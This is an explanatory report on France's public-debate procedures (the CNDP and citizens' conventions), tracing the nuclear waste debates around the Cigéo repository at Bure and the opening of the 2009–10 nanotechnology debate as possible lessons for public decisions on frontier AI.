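# French public debates on nuclear waste, nanotechnology and climate, and their lessons for decisions on frontier AI

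## How do French public debates and citizens' conventions work?

France has two public bodies that involve citizens in large decisions before they are final. The Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP, the national commission for public debate) has organised open debates since 1997 on motorways, nuclear reactors, power lines and occasionally national policies. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) is a constitutional assembly where unions, employers and associations have seats. It hosts the national citizens' conventions, where about 150 people drawn by lot work for months on one question. In both cases, a company, a ministry or Parliament makes the final decision.

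Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies and governments decide whether to train and release such models, and under which restrictions. Most of the people who will live with the results have no say, and outsiders find the technical case hard to check. Nuclear waste and nanotechnology raised similar difficulties, and France put both to public debate, which is the main reason to look at its procedures. The comparison is loose, because most French debates were about particular projects. The CNDP's *Bilans des débats publics* (2012) lists some sixty debates held between 2002 and 2012, and only three dealt with general options: nuclear waste, transport in the Rhône valley, and nanotechnology.

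### The legal history

The Barnier law of 2 February 1995, named after the environment minister at the time, provided for a commission to organise debates on projects with a significant effect on the environment. The commission started work on 4 September 1997 with the extension of the port of Le Havre, and by 2002 it had held six debates. In 1998 France signed the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and access to the courts. A law of 27 February 2002 made the commission, known as the CNDP, an independent administrative authority, which means that it acts in the name of the State but the government cannot give it orders.

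Participation became a constitutional right in 2005. Article 7 of the Environment Charter gives everyone the right, within limits that Parliament sets, to obtain environmental information held by public authorities and to take part in preparing public decisions that affect the environment. A company's decision to release software is not a public decision or, on its face, an environmental one, so it seems to fall outside the right to participate.

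A 2010 law enlarged the CNDP to 25 members and required that the public learn what came of each debate. The ordinance of 3 August 2016 increased the CNDP's workload more than the 2010 law did. It let the owners of smaller projects ask the CNDP for a guarantor, a neutral person who checks that the public is informed and heard. According to the CNDP's *Rapport annuel 2025*, the 2016 reforms multiplied the number of cases by seven. By the end of 2025, the CNDP had organised 120 public debates, overseen 579 consultations and carried out 99 advisory missions.

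Full public debates are the exception. Of the 69 referrals the CNDP handled in 2025, four led to a debate and 27 to a prior consultation, which is a lighter procedure. Another 26 opened the follow-up phase of earlier cases.

### One case from start to finish

The process begins with a referral (*saisine*), which must come early, while it is still open whether the project should exist at all. For the largest projects, defined by thresholds set by decree, the project owner (the company or public body proposing the project) must make the referral. The threshold for a new motorway is €455 million or 40 kilometres, while a new nuclear power site must be referred whatever its cost. Referral is optional for projects that reach only a second, lower set of thresholds (€230 million or 20 kilometres for a new motorway), and third parties can make it if the owner does not.

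National plans that require an environmental assessment must also go to the CNDP. The list of these plans expressly excludes the multiyear energy programme and the national low-carbon strategy, the two texts in which the State sets its energy and climate course (CNDP, 2026). For smaller projects with at least €5 million of public money, third parties can request a procedure through the prefect, the State's local representative. The government, 60 members of Parliament or 500,000 citizens can request a national debate on the reform of a public policy if the policy affects the environment or land use. A national debate on AI would probably have to be requested this way.

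The CNDP's members then choose between a public debate and a prior consultation. They chose a debate for a plant that EDF, the state-owned electricity company, wanted to build at Fessenheim to recycle slightly radioactive metal, because of the project's environmental effects, its economic and social stakes and its bearing on national planning. Smaller projects usually get a prior consultation. In the CNDP's *Communiqué de décisions 1er juillet 2026* (2026), for example, a factory for aircraft engine pylons near Toulouse receives a prior consultation and two guarantors.

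A prior consultation lasts between 15 days and three months. The project owner runs it, the guarantor monitors it, and the CNDP has to approve the plan and can change it. The changes may be modest. The CNDP's *Communiqué de décisions du 6 mai 2026* (2026) records one case in which the members approved the owner's programme after adding a fourth local meeting.

The project owner does not control the format of a public debate. The CNDP appoints a special commission for each debate, which chairs the meetings and is responsible for their impartiality. The owner writes a file describing the project and its purpose, costs and likely effects, and the CNDP decides when the file is complete enough to present to the public. The CNDP can also order independent studies. Debates officially last four to six months, although two that ended in 2025 lasted about three and a half.

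The Gravelines debate concerned a proposal by EDF and the grid operator RTE for two large reactors on reclaimed land near Dunkirk, at an estimated €16.9 billion. Between September 2024 and January 2025, a six-member team held 11 public meetings and 34 other events, including site visits and online seminars, and 2,365 people took part in person or online. Organisations submitted 84 "stakeholder papers", which are short position papers that the team publishes. People argued about sea-level rise, the warming of the North Sea by cooling water, and the chance that an accident at one of the neighbouring industrial sites could set off another. Some also complained that the legislative calendar in Paris had settled the choice of nuclear power before the local debate was over. Similar complaints about how the question of whether a project is needed gets decided recur in the French cases.

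After the last meeting, the special commission writes a full account, and the president of the CNDP adds a closing report that records the arguments without taking sides. The owner must then publish a reasoned decision stating whether it will continue, what it will change, and which of the public's arguments it accepts or rejects. The CNDP gives these dates and costs for the four debates that ended in 2025.

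| Debate | Held | Stakeholder papers | Closing report | Owner's decision | Cost of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reactors at Gravelines | 17 Sept 2024 to 17 Jan 2025 | 84 | 17 March 2025 | 20 May 2025 | €1.62 million |
| Metal recycling plant at Fessenheim | 10 Oct 2024 to 7 Feb 2025 | 84 | 7 April 2025 | 7 July 2025 | €1.11 million |
| Two reactors at Bugey | 28 Jan to 15 May 2025 | 97 | 15 July 2025 | 25 Sept 2025 | €1.62 million |
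| Industrial projects around Fos and the Berre lagoon | 2 April to 13 July 2025 | 138 | 13 Sept 2025 | 18 Dec 2025 | €1.17 million |

The project owners paid about 90% of the cost of each debate. The Gravelines debate cost about 0.01% of the estimated price of the reactors, and the process took eight months from the first meeting to the owner's decision. The debate around Fos was the first to cover several projects in the same area, which a 2023 law on green industry allows. The law made this possible because people at earlier consultations had kept asking about the combined effects of plants that each owner presented separately.

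The continuing consultation begins with the project owner's decision. The CNDP examines the owner's published reply, issues an opinion on how well it answers the public, and appoints one or more guarantors who follow the project until the public inquiry. This phase can last for years. In 2025, 89 of the procedures under way were in this phase, while nine debates were in preparation, in progress or just finished.

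The public inquiry is a separate legal step that comes much later, when the owner has finished an application for a permit. An inquiry commissioner collects comments for at least 30 days, then gives an opinion for or against the project, which the CNDP never does. By then, the question of whether the project is needed is mostly settled in practice. The inquiry may be phased out. Loureiro, Berger and Colin (2026), in *Justice environnementale*, a guide for the environmental federation France Nature Environnement Ile-de-France, explain that the 2023 law created a three-month "parallel" consultation to replace it, in which the public comments while officials are still examining the file. They add that few owners have risked using the new form, because its rules are confusing and a court might overturn a permit based on them.

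### What the CNDP cannot do

The CNDP cannot open a case on its own initiative, and its members, debate teams and guarantors may not express a view on the project. The closing report is not binding. Even if people object throughout a four-month debate, the project owner may build what it first proposed, as long as it gives its reasons. The CNDP also insists that a debate is neither a poll nor a referendum. Its teams collect arguments, and an argument gains no formal weight when more people repeat it.

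Publicity is therefore the CNDP's main instrument, and the reactor programme is a fair test of its effect. After a first debate on the whole programme in 2022–23, the CNDP published an opinion on 4 September 2024 that the answers from EDF and the State were insufficient. The Gravelines debate still opened thirteen days later, and the Bugey debate followed in January 2025. The missing answers became a major subject at both. The CNDP's president, Marc Papinutti, acknowledged in the annual report that questions about the cost and financing of the reactors were still open when the cycle of debates ended in 2025.

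The courts can enforce the participation procedure somewhat more strongly than the CNDP can alone. As Loureiro and colleagues explain, a judge can annul a permit if a flaw in the procedure deprived the public of full information or influenced the authority's decision. Project owners therefore have good reason to follow the procedure, even though they remain free to decide the substance of their projects. It is harder to tell how often debates change that substance. The CESE repeats a CNDP figure that 58% of projects undergo substantial changes after a public debate, but the CNDP organises the debates and is estimating its own usefulness. The figure also measures changes to projects, which may not include abandonment.

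The government also controls which projects reach the CNDP, since it can change the list by decree. In December 2024 the Ministère de la transition écologique, in a draft *Décret modifiant les catégories de projets soumis à la Commission nationale* (2024), proposed to remove all industrial plants from the list, though industrial plants still appear in the CNDP's report for 2025. A second draft followed in September 2025, and in the CNDP's *Avis de la Commission nationale du débat public* (2025), the members complained that nobody had told them about it. According to Loureiro and colleagues, the final decree of 2 March 2026 ended mandatory referral for data centres, which are relevant to AI, as well as for undersea power lines and the grid connections of offshore wind farms.

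### Panels drawn by lot

Anyone can attend a public debate, and those who do tend to have a stake in the matter, such as neighbours, employees, campaigners and local politicians. This helps organisers find every argument, but makes it hard to learn what the wider public would think after hearing them. Citizens' conferences and citizens' conventions try to find that out by selecting people with no particular connection to the subject and giving them time to study it.

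In a citizens' conference, the organiser recruits a small panel, usually of 15 to 20 people, trains them over a few weekends and lets them question experts. The panel then writes a joint opinion. The model came from Denmark, and the French Parliament's office for science and technology used it in 1998 for genetically modified crops. Whoever commissions the conference chooses the topic and receives the opinion, but has no legal duty to reply, unlike the owner of a power line after a public debate.

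A citizens' convention has about 150 members and takes months. For the first one, on climate, the government asked the members to find measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The CESE organised the work. According to the CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), the members spent more than eight months on hearings and discussion, handed 149 proposals to the government on 21 June 2020, and met President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée eight days later.

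A 2021 reform made this part of the CESE's regular work. The CESE may now consult the public at the request of the prime minister or the president of either house of Parliament, or on its own initiative. Lenoir (2026), in *Finances publiques*, notes that until this autumn it had acted only at the request of the executive, which after climate asked for conventions on the end of life and on how children's time is organised. In those cases the executive set the question and would also have to respond to the convention's conclusions, so it could choose a question whose answer it was ready to hear.

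The convention on public finances that opened on 27 November 2026 breaks with that pattern, because the CESE called it without waiting for a government request. According to *Convention citoyenne sur les finances publiques*, a notice on the government's information site Vie publique, 150 people drawn by lot will meet until 21 March 2027, and a governance committee set up in September chose the question they will answer, which is what priorities and choices would bring the deficit down and prepare for the future. The members can call for extra hearings. Acting on its own initiative gives the CESE independence, but leaves it without a politician who asked for the answer and would look foolish ignoring it altogether.

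What should happen to such answers is now under debate in Paris. In September 2026 the Court of Auditors, which audits the French State, criticised a proliferation of participation schemes. Jacquot (2026) reports in *Grand débat, conventions, enquêtes* that the court wants a right of follow-up for questions that others refer to the CESE. The owner's reasoned decision already provides roughly this after a public debate. Two months later a minister received a report on the same subject. According to the summary in Vie publique's *Crise démocratique*, it concludes that the "participatory turn" since 2017 has not answered the country's democratic crisis. The CESE's future is also uncertain. The new convention, which the CESE convened, will deliver its proposals in March, during a presidential campaign. In *Réconcilier des normes budgétaires et des aspirations populaires*, Carbonnet (2026) names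 two candidates who want to abolish the CESE, Édouard Philippe and Marine Le Pen.

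## Did twenty years of debate on nuclear waste change what was decided?

Between 2005 and 2026, France held four public debates on radioactive waste, two citizens' conferences and more than eight years of continuing consultation. Most of this concerned a plan to bury the country's most radioactive waste about 500 metres underground near Bure, a village in eastern France. Parliament and successive governments kept to that plan throughout. The public had more influence on how to carry it out, especially on testing, the timetable and whether the waste could be taken out again.

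Cigéo, the planned repository, would take high-level waste, which comes mainly from reprocessing spent reactor fuel, and long-lived intermediate-level waste, which includes the metal structures that surrounded the fuel. Together, according to the CNDP's *Bilan du débat public* (2014), they make up about 3% of the volume of French radioactive waste and more than 99% of its radioactivity. By 2013, about 30% of the high-level waste and 60% of the intermediate-level waste planned for Cigéo already existed. Even if France gave up nuclear power, it would have to put this waste somewhere. The question of need is therefore whether to bury the waste or keep it where people can watch over it.

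### Bury it or store it: the debate of 2005–06

In 1991, Parliament ordered fifteen years of research on three ways of dealing with the waste: burial in deep rock, long-term storage at or just below the surface, and separation and transmutation, which means extracting the longest-lived elements and converting them into less troublesome ones in a reactor. The government then had to report back with a bill. In February 2005, two ministers asked the CNDP to hold a debate first, though they were not required to. The CNDP had never organised a debate on a general policy question. The ministers wanted the results by January 2006 so that they could present the bill in the first half of that year.

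The special commission, chaired by the CNDP's vice-president Georges Mercadal, gave critics an unusual place in the debate. It asked Benjamin Dessus, Bernard Laponche and Yves Marignac, three energy experts known for their criticism of nuclear power, to write a counter-analysis. Their text went into the debate file beside those of the ministries, the nuclear companies and Andra, the national agency for radioactive waste. *Compte-rendu du débat public sur les options générales en matière de gestion* (Mercadal, Boullier and colleagues, 2006) records 13 meetings between 12 September 2005 and 13 January 2006, with about 3,000 attendees and some 500 questions from the floor. The debate cost €2.46 million.

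A local collective against burial refused to attend from the start, as did Sortir du nucléaire, a national network that campaigns to end nuclear power. Each still wrote two stakeholder papers. The collective considered the debate too short and not national enough. It focused on a petition for a local referendum and gathered between 45,000 and 50,000 signatures. The network wanted France to stop producing waste before discussing what to do with it.

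Several large environmental organisations attended the waste debate at first but left over a dispute about defence secrecy. The dispute had broken out in September 2005 in a separate debate on a new reactor, and six national associations made their participation in both debates depend on how it was handled. According to the CNDP's *Bilan du débat public sur les options générales en matière de gestion* (2006), five of them stopped attending the waste meetings for good in mid-October: Agir pour l'environnement, Friends of the Earth, France Nature Environnement, Greenpeace and Réseau Action Climat. The critical experts stayed away from one meeting, on 22 October, and returned on 14 November, when the organisers devoted part of a meeting in Caen to secrecy. Mercadal and colleagues report that Greenpeace representatives also discussed secrecy there with the senior defence official, so the break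 was perhaps less complete than the *Bilan* suggests.

Protesters did not stop any of the meetings, though they made a good deal of noise outside the first one, in Bar-le-Duc, and for almost an hour at the entrance in Nancy. The organisers dropped two meetings they had considered holding in Blois and Toulouse, with the agreement of the other participants, who felt in early November that the debate had already covered the arguments. These accounts come from the organisers, who have an interest in reporting a success, but they also name the groups that refused to take part and explain those groups' reasons at length.

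The main question was whether to bury the waste or store it. Supporters of burial argued that the generation that had used the electricity should deal with the waste, and that storage would leave later generations with a permanent duty to guard it. Supporters of storage replied that people can inspect and repair stored containers and benefit from later advances in science. Boullier, Ceccaldi and colleagues (2006), in *Résumé du Compte-rendu du débat public sur les options générales*, report that the scientists themselves agreed the choice was an ethical one between trusting society to last and trusting geology. But the mere suggestion that the nuclear site at Marcoule might host storage alarmed residents of the Rhône valley.

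For much of the debate, people spoke of storage as a way of waiting for burial. Then some began to treat it as a long-term solution, with facilities that later generations would renew, and several firm opponents of burial said they did not object to this. Under the compromise that followed, the new law would provide for further experiments on burial and a prototype of long-term storage, and the country would choose between them at the next deadline, around 2020. The critical experts wanted the prototype so that there would be a real choice in ten or fifteen years. The closing report, dated 27 January 2006, noted that apparently nobody had criticised the idea.

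Parliament did not adopt the compromise. The law of 28 June 2006 made reversible deep burial the reference solution, gave storage a supporting role, and aimed to open the repository in 2025. The environmental associations felt ignored. A federation of nuclear workers' unions also complained that the bill favoured burial and took too little account of the debate. It thought all three lines of research should have continued at the same level. The member of Parliament William Dumas relayed its complaint in *déchets radioactifs*, a written question to the ecology minister.

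The government had expert support from the nuclear safety authority (ASN), which advised on 1 February 2006, five days after the closing report, that long-term storage could not be a definitive solution and that deep burial appeared unavoidable. This is a serious argument against relying on storage forever, but a weaker one against building a prototype, which was meant to keep the choice open while research on burial continued.

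The 2005–06 debate had more success with the scope of the law. The government's file covered only high-level and long-lived intermediate-level waste, while participants agreed that the law should cover all radioactive waste and materials, including spent fuel that might be reused or one day count as waste. The 2006 law adopted this wider scope. It also required another public debate before Andra could apply to build a repository, and a further law on the conditions of reversibility. It is hard to say how much of this came from the debate. Ministry officials presented an outline of the bill at the Marseille meeting in November, seven weeks before the debate ended. The CNDP praised them for their openness, but the early outline also fits the suspicion that they had largely made up their minds.

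### The blocked debate of 2013

A second debate was mandatory, but Parliament had already chosen deep burial. Many experts and campaigners called the Cigéo debate a sham because a public debate is supposed to cover whether a project should exist. In November 2012, 44 associations asked the President of the Republic to postpone it until after a planned law on the energy transition. They argued that the future of nuclear power should come before the future of its waste, and that they lacked the people to follow two debates at once. They also pointed to what had happened to the storage proposal in 2006. The CNDP kept to its dates, and many associations announced a boycott.

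The special commission had planned 14 public meetings, eight of them in Meuse and Haute-Marne, the two departments (counties) on whose border the site lies. The first was held in the village hall at Bure on 23 May 2013. According to the commission's own account, the CPDP's *Compte rendu du débat public* (2014), about thirty opponents passed through the security check and drowned out the loudspeakers as soon as the meeting opened, while around a hundred others demonstrated outside. The chairman gave up on the meeting. A second attempt on 17 June, in a hall in Bar-le-Duc that was easier to protect, ended the same way. Patricia Andriot, a Green regional politician who opposed Cigéo but supported the debate, tried for 40 minutes to explain her objections to the project, but the audience could not hear her. Opponents said they would do the same everywhere, and the organisers abandoned the remaining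 meetings.

The CNDP asked the authorities to ensure that the debate could take place calmly, but nothing concrete came of this. It also commissioned a poll of 600 residents of the two departments. In the poll, 68% called the debate useful and 83% thought that the opponents should take part, but only 47% expected anyone to take the public's views into account, while 49% did not. About half of the local population therefore shared the doubts about the result held by the small minority who shouted down the meetings.

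In July, the CNDP extended the debate by two months, to 15 December 2013, and asked for small meetings in town halls, markets and schools instead. These mostly failed too. Meetings reserved for local politicians went ahead normally, but in Rachecourt-sur-Marne only some twenty opponents of the debate turned up, and about thirty demonstrators blocked the meeting in Bonnet. Two secondary schools volunteered to host presentations but withdrew the day before.

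The online debates went better. Between July and November, the special commission broadcast nine evening discussions in which a journalist put the public's questions to Andra, officials and independent experts. The CNDP counted 9,337 connections and argued that this was far more people than the public meetings could have reached. But only 3,397 of the connections were live, or about 380 per evening, and the same person could connect several times. Dessus, one of the critics, walked out of the evening on costs after a few minutes because the file still lacked the updated financial figures that the CNDP had asked for when it approved the file in February. The only estimates available ranged from €13.5 billion to €36 billion.

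The public was active in writing, sending 1,508 questions and 497 opinions to the debate's website, and organisations sent 154 stakeholder papers. The most common subject of the opinions, raised in 118 of them, was whether to go ahead with Cigéo, although Parliament had named burial as the reference solution. Members of Parliament for the area, the two departmental councils, employers and three large unions supported the project, often on condition that Andra solved the remaining safety problems. The Greens in the regional councils rejected it outright. Global Chance, the association of critical energy experts that Dessus chaired, thought it more urgent to make the existing storage of spent fuel safer.

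Christian Leyrit, the CNDP's president, insisted in the closing report that a debate had taken place, but three members of the special commission publicly disagreed. In a June 2014 article in the online newspaper Mediapart, which the anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre reposted as *Commission nationale du déni du public*, they called the debate a failure. They compared it with the 2005 debate, when Mercadal had read the mandate broadly and let people question nuclear policy itself.

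Leyrit put only part of the blame on the disruption. According to the closing report, many citizens who had not joined in the shouting also felt powerless and believed that the authorities had disregarded the debate of 2005–06. Andra had also awarded contracts for Cigéo in the middle of the debate, as if everything were already settled. A large majority of participants and independent experts found the timetable in the 2006 law much too tight, and so did IRSN, the public institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety. Leyrit therefore suggested a pilot stage. If Andra failed to show during this stage that it controlled the risks, it could remove the test packages. The decision on whether to continue building the repository and put it into routine use would come only after this stage.

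### Seventeen citizens and Andra's reply

The CNDP also responded to the blocked meetings by holding a citizens' conference, the second in its history. The polling institute Ipsos drew up a list, from which the organisers chose 17 people of varied ages and occupations. Nearly half lived in Meuse or Haute-Marne. A steering committee chose the speakers for the training, and a separate committee evaluated the process, so that Andra had no control over either. The panel trained for two weekends, starting in December 2013. On the third weekend, it chose its own themes and guests and questioned 26 people at six round tables in front of an audience. Two days later, on 3 February 2014, it presented a unanimous opinion.

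The Conférence de citoyens' *Avis du panel de citoyens* (2014) says the panel was not opposed in principle to authorising Cigéo, provided that Andra took the time to run full-scale tests and the results were satisfactory. The panel's main argument was that the most dangerous waste has to cool for at least sixty years before burial, so there was no real urgency to decide, and the country could use those years for experiments and for research on alternatives. The panel also rejected the usual talk of "future generations", writing that its members had inherited nuclear waste themselves and were already the second generation to deal with it.

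The panel's opinion is quite detailed for a group of lay people, and in it they admitted what they could not settle. They declined to judge the cost of Cigéo because they lacked the information. They also noticed that Andra and an outside consultant disagreed about whether the rock under Bure could supply usable geothermal heat. This mattered because safety rules require the site to avoid exceptional underground resources, which later generations might drill for. The members disagreed on one matter, with a minority questioning the payment of public money to private companies in the name of local development.

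Andra had to reply to the public debate within three months of the closing report. Its board adopted a decision on 5 May 2014, unanimously according to an Andra press release (Andra, 2014). The table compares the panel's main requests with the text of the decision that Andra sent to the CNDP (Andra, 2014).

| The panel's request, February 2014 | Andra's decision, May 2014 |
|---|---|
| Full-scale tests in real conditions, with satisfactory results, as a condition for accepting Cigéo | A pilot phase when the repository opens, first without radioactive waste and then with it |
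| More time, because the timetable for official permits is unrealistic | Application at the end of 2017 instead of 2015; authorisation around 2020 instead of 2018; opening still in 2025, now as the pilot phase |
| The ability to retrieve waste packages until the end of operation | A design that aims to allow retrieval during about a century of operation, with retrieval tests in the pilot phase |
| A continued search for alternative solutions | Further research on methods that complement burial |
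| Rail transport right into the site | A connection to the national rail network |
| Lasting memory of the site, with the duty to pass it on written into the project's founding act | Memory for as long as possible as an objective, and further research on it |
| An estimate of the cost of a major disaster before any commitment | An updated estimate of the project's cost in 2014 |
| Independent studies of geothermal resources, and a health study of residents before any nuclear installation | No specific decision |

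Andra granted the rail link in full and retrieval almost in full. The pilot phase is harder to judge. Leyrit had proposed that the decision to continue building should come after the pilot stage rather than when the State grants the authorisation. Andra placed its pilot phase after the authorisation and five years of construction. A bad result could still prevent routine operation, but by then the State would have approved the repository and had the companies that produce the waste pay for its first part. Under Andra's plan, routine operation would also begin after an assessment written by Andra. The panel's wording does not make clear whether the panel would have accepted this.

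It is also difficult to say how much of the change the public caused, because experts were asking for much the same things. ASN had said that it could not take a firm position on some of Andra's choices from the file as it stood, and IRSN warned against rushing. Andra would probably have needed more time anyway, since part of the safety evidence had to come from work at the site that would not be finished by 2015. The link between the debate and the pilot phase is clearer. Andra's decision quotes the passage of the closing report that suggested the phase, and *Critères de réussite et points de vigilance de la phase industrielle pilote* (2025), by ANCCLI, the national association of the local information committees around nuclear sites, also traces it to what citizens asked for in 2013. Without the debate, Andra might have run similar tests, but it would have been freer to define and shorten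 them.

Andra decided to continue with Cigéo. It said the main reason was that Parliament had chosen deep burial in 2006, and it listed the closing report of the 2005–06 debate among the foundations of that choice. This must have annoyed the people who had attended that debate and seen Parliament pass over their compromise. Participants in 2013 had also asked for work on other solutions. Andra replied cautiously, promising research on operations complementary to burial, which does not commit anyone to looking for a replacement.

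### From the pilot phase to the public inquiry

In 2016, Parliament passed the promised law on reversibility. According to a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the law also covers the pilot phase, so a proposal from the public debate became law within about two years. Reversibility is broader than retrievability, which is only the technical ability to take packages out. Andra proposed defining reversibility in 2014 as the ability to offer the next generation choices about the waste, such as removing packages or sealing off parts of the repository. The citizens' panel had complained that some of the experts it heard confused the two terms, and had insisted that reversibility is worthless without retrievability.

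Andra asked the CNDP for guarantors in October 2017, and the continuing consultation began. Its first phase, from 2018 to 2021, dealt mainly with local matters such as water, energy, roads and the railway. The second, in 2021 and 2022, was national, dealt with the pilot phase and included another citizens' conference. The third accompanied the official examination of Andra's application. Andra submitted the application in January 2023, five years later than the date it had announced in 2014.

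The guarantors' report, *Rapport final de la concertation continue* (Campagne and Morand, 2026), records 67 meetings and nearly 2,600 participants between 2018 and 2026. The debate of 2005–06 attracted more people in four months. Some recent consultations were very small. The one in 2024 on the aims of the pilot phase involved 278 people, of whom 11 used the online module, and the one in 2025 on reversibility involved 107. This is little public participation for an installation meant to operate for a century, although the subject had become so technical that a larger turnout was perhaps unlikely.

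The results were mostly practical. A group of about twenty residents has followed the preparation of the building works since 2023, and Andra included their concerns in the specifications for contractors. Associations and local committees also took part in the technical review of the application. With the safety experts, they developed a scenario in which society breaks down and people abandon the site before it is closed, and the safety authority used it in its assessment. This is one of the few cases in which the public changed the questions the experts examined. But they were testing the repository's design, and could no longer influence the decision in principle to have one.

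The wider questions moved to the national waste plan, the State's periodic programme for all radioactive materials and waste. The debate on its fifth edition lasted from 17 April to 25 September 2019. According to the CNDP's *Débat public Plan national de gestion des matières et des déchets radioactifs* (2019), the State had put forward five questions about the plan's content, but the public gave equal weight to two other subjects, the waste intended for Cigéo and how the whole system is governed. Parliament had chosen burial thirteen years earlier, but people raised the subject again as soon as they had a forum.

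The State has since used the plan to address some of the questions that Cigéo's own procedures left open. The plan must set the aims of the pilot phase and the criteria for its success, and specify how the public will take part in the main steps that follow. It also led in 2025 to a committee on the ethics of radioactive waste, and another committee now examines alternatives to deep burial. These bodies give critics a place to argue their case, but none has reopened the choice made in 2006. A further debate, from October 2025 to February 2026, prepared the sixth edition of the plan, but by then the local associations that oppose Cigéo had stopped attending public debates.

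The CNDP had one more chance to widen the discussion. When more than ten years have passed since a debate's closing report, it must check whether the circumstances that justify the project have changed substantially. Andra asked it to do so in October 2025. On 5 November, the CNDP decided that the aims and main features of Cigéo were the same as in 2013 and that public participation did not need to restart before the inquiry. The decision is defensible on the legal criterion, but it is awkward because the 2013 debate, whose closing report was still valid, had held almost none of its public meetings.

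### The guarantors' report and the inquiry of 2026

In their final report, delivered on 7 May 2026, Campagne and Morand praise the participants, who had mastered a difficult subject and, in their view, made the expert assessment more robust. But they also describe weariness and a kind of resignation. Associations that wanted to follow everything struggled with the many meetings and committees, and as the project advanced, people saw less that they could still influence. After years of work, some felt that their views weren't really being taken into account. The local opposing associations left the official procedures and turned to demonstrations and to occupying a disused railway station at Luméville. Their departure matters more than their number, because they were the groups most likely to ask whether Cigéo should exist.

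The guarantors found that people raised ethical questions at every stage but did not always have a suitable place to discuss them. People wanted to discuss whether the local population had consented, and what right a democracy has to decide for a period much longer than its institutions are likely to last, but the consultation offered them sessions on building works and test criteria. The 2014 citizens' panel had put ethics at the centre of its opinion, and participants in the first two debates had also made it central. A committee on ethics was not set up until 2025, and the guarantors want its discussions to reach more people.

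Twelve years after Andra promised a pilot phase, the guarantors reported that its course, its limits and the criteria for judging it were still not set out clearly enough for part of the public. Some people also could not tell who would decide what at each step. The next national waste plans are supposed to provide the details. Supporters of Cigéo find this reasonable, since a pilot phase is meant to answer questions that nobody can answer in advance. Opponents ask how the State can authorise a repository while so much is unknown. Both views are internally consistent, and more information about the tests would probably not reconcile them.

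The State then made matters worse by bringing the opening of the public inquiry forward from September 2026 to 18 May. Several organisations had asked for a longer inquiry and for more time to wait for the results of studies in progress. The change forced the guarantors to write their report under pressure. It also led to the cancellation of the meetings at which the public was to hear what the consultation had achieved and say what it expected next. Campagne and Morand openly regretted this and warned that it weakened trust. Four months can hardly have mattered to the project, since the date given at the parliamentary hearing for the partial opening of the repository was about 2050, a quarter of a century later than the 2006 law had intended. The 2014 panel ultimately got far more time than Andra had offered it, though most of the delay must have had causes other than the debate.

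The inquiry's opinion, made public in September 2026, was favourable, subject to two reservations. Authorisation requires a government decree, the last step under the 2006 law.

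## Why did the 2009–10 nanotechnology debate break down, and what came of it?

Nanotechnology is the design and use of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, where a familiar substance can become much more reactive. Manufacturers already used such materials in cosmetics, packaging and medicines when the CNDP opened a national debate on them in October 2009. The debate covered a whole field of research and industry, whereas the waste debates had dealt with a known stock of waste and, later, a single site. Protesters stopped some of the 17 public meetings, and the organisers held the last ones behind closed doors. The main rule that followed came from a law Parliament had passed ten weeks before the debate opened.

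### How seven ministries came to ask the question

The idea was more than three years old by then. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government said that the prime minister had promised on 31 May 2006 to hold a large public debate on nanotechnology. The idea came up again in the Grenelle de l'environnement, the environmental policy talks that President Nicolas Sarkozy launched in 2007. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported in *La France va débattre des nanotechnologies* that the Grenelle's working group on health had asked for a debate on controlling the potential risks of nanomaterials.

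The government's nanotechnology referral to the CNDP was much wider, covering the general options for developing and regulating the field. Seven ministries signed it in February 2009, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Public debate*: ecology, economy and industry, labour, agriculture, research, defence and health. In August, Parliament made the debate a legal commitment in article 42 of the first Grenelle law.

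Jean Bergougnoux, a former head of EDF, chaired the special commission. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Discuter avant qu'il ne soit trop tard*, he cited Chernobyl, contaminated blood, asbestos and genetically modified crops, and said the State no longer wanted people to be able to say it had decided without them. He acknowledged that only a few per cent of the French could explain what nanotechnologies were.

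Seven ministries with different aims were the project owner in this debate. In *Democratic Experiments*, a study of nanotechnology and democracy in Europe and the United States, the sociologist Brice Laurent (2017) describes meeting the ministerial adviser who had to assemble their file for the debate. The research ministry stressed the importance of nanotechnology for French science. The health ministry doubted that it was suitable to weigh risks against benefits in the usual way, and wanted new ways of managing uncertainty. Laurent found the finished file somewhat self-contradictory because it presented nanotechnology as a source of new products and a research programme in need of public money, but also as a possible danger to health that nobody could yet measure.

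The CNDP was used to debates about a particular place, so the organisers tied each meeting to local industry. The public would discuss cosmetics in Orléans and textiles in Lille. In Clermont-Ferrand, home of the tyre maker Michelin, the evening began with the car industry and a Michelin speaker, according to the CPDP's *Programme du débat public de Clermont-Ferrand* (2009). In Caen the subject was materials and construction. The CPDP's *Programme du débat public de Caen* (2009) lists eight speakers, most from laboratories and companies and only one from an environmental association.

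Participants went beyond these themes. According to Laurent, people at the Orléans meeting also raised worker safety and the effect of tiny electronic devices on privacy, and others questioned the value of the whole national programme.

### Seventeen meetings, most of them disrupted

In June 2009, Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group that reposted the attack on the Cigéo debate, called for a boycott of the nanotechnology debate, which it regarded as a campaign to make people accept the technology. Bergougnoux wrote to the group in July to express his regret, and it printed his letter in *Aujourd'hui le Nanomonde 16*. The meetings began in Strasbourg in October and continued in Toulouse, Orléans and Bordeaux. After one or two calm evenings, activists systematically disrupted them with noise and theatrical gestures. In mid-November, the organisers had to call off the meeting in Lille.

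The opposition had started in Grenoble. Between 2002 and 2005, the regional administration, the city and the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, invested €193 million in Minatec, a large nanotechnology research centre, without first holding a public debate. The philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent gives this figure in *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (2021). She also took part in these events as president of Vivagora, an association that organised debates on new technologies. She suggests that the government decided on a national debate because of the protests at Minatec's opening in June 2006. The prime minister had promised the debate slightly before the opening, although activists had been campaigning for years by then.

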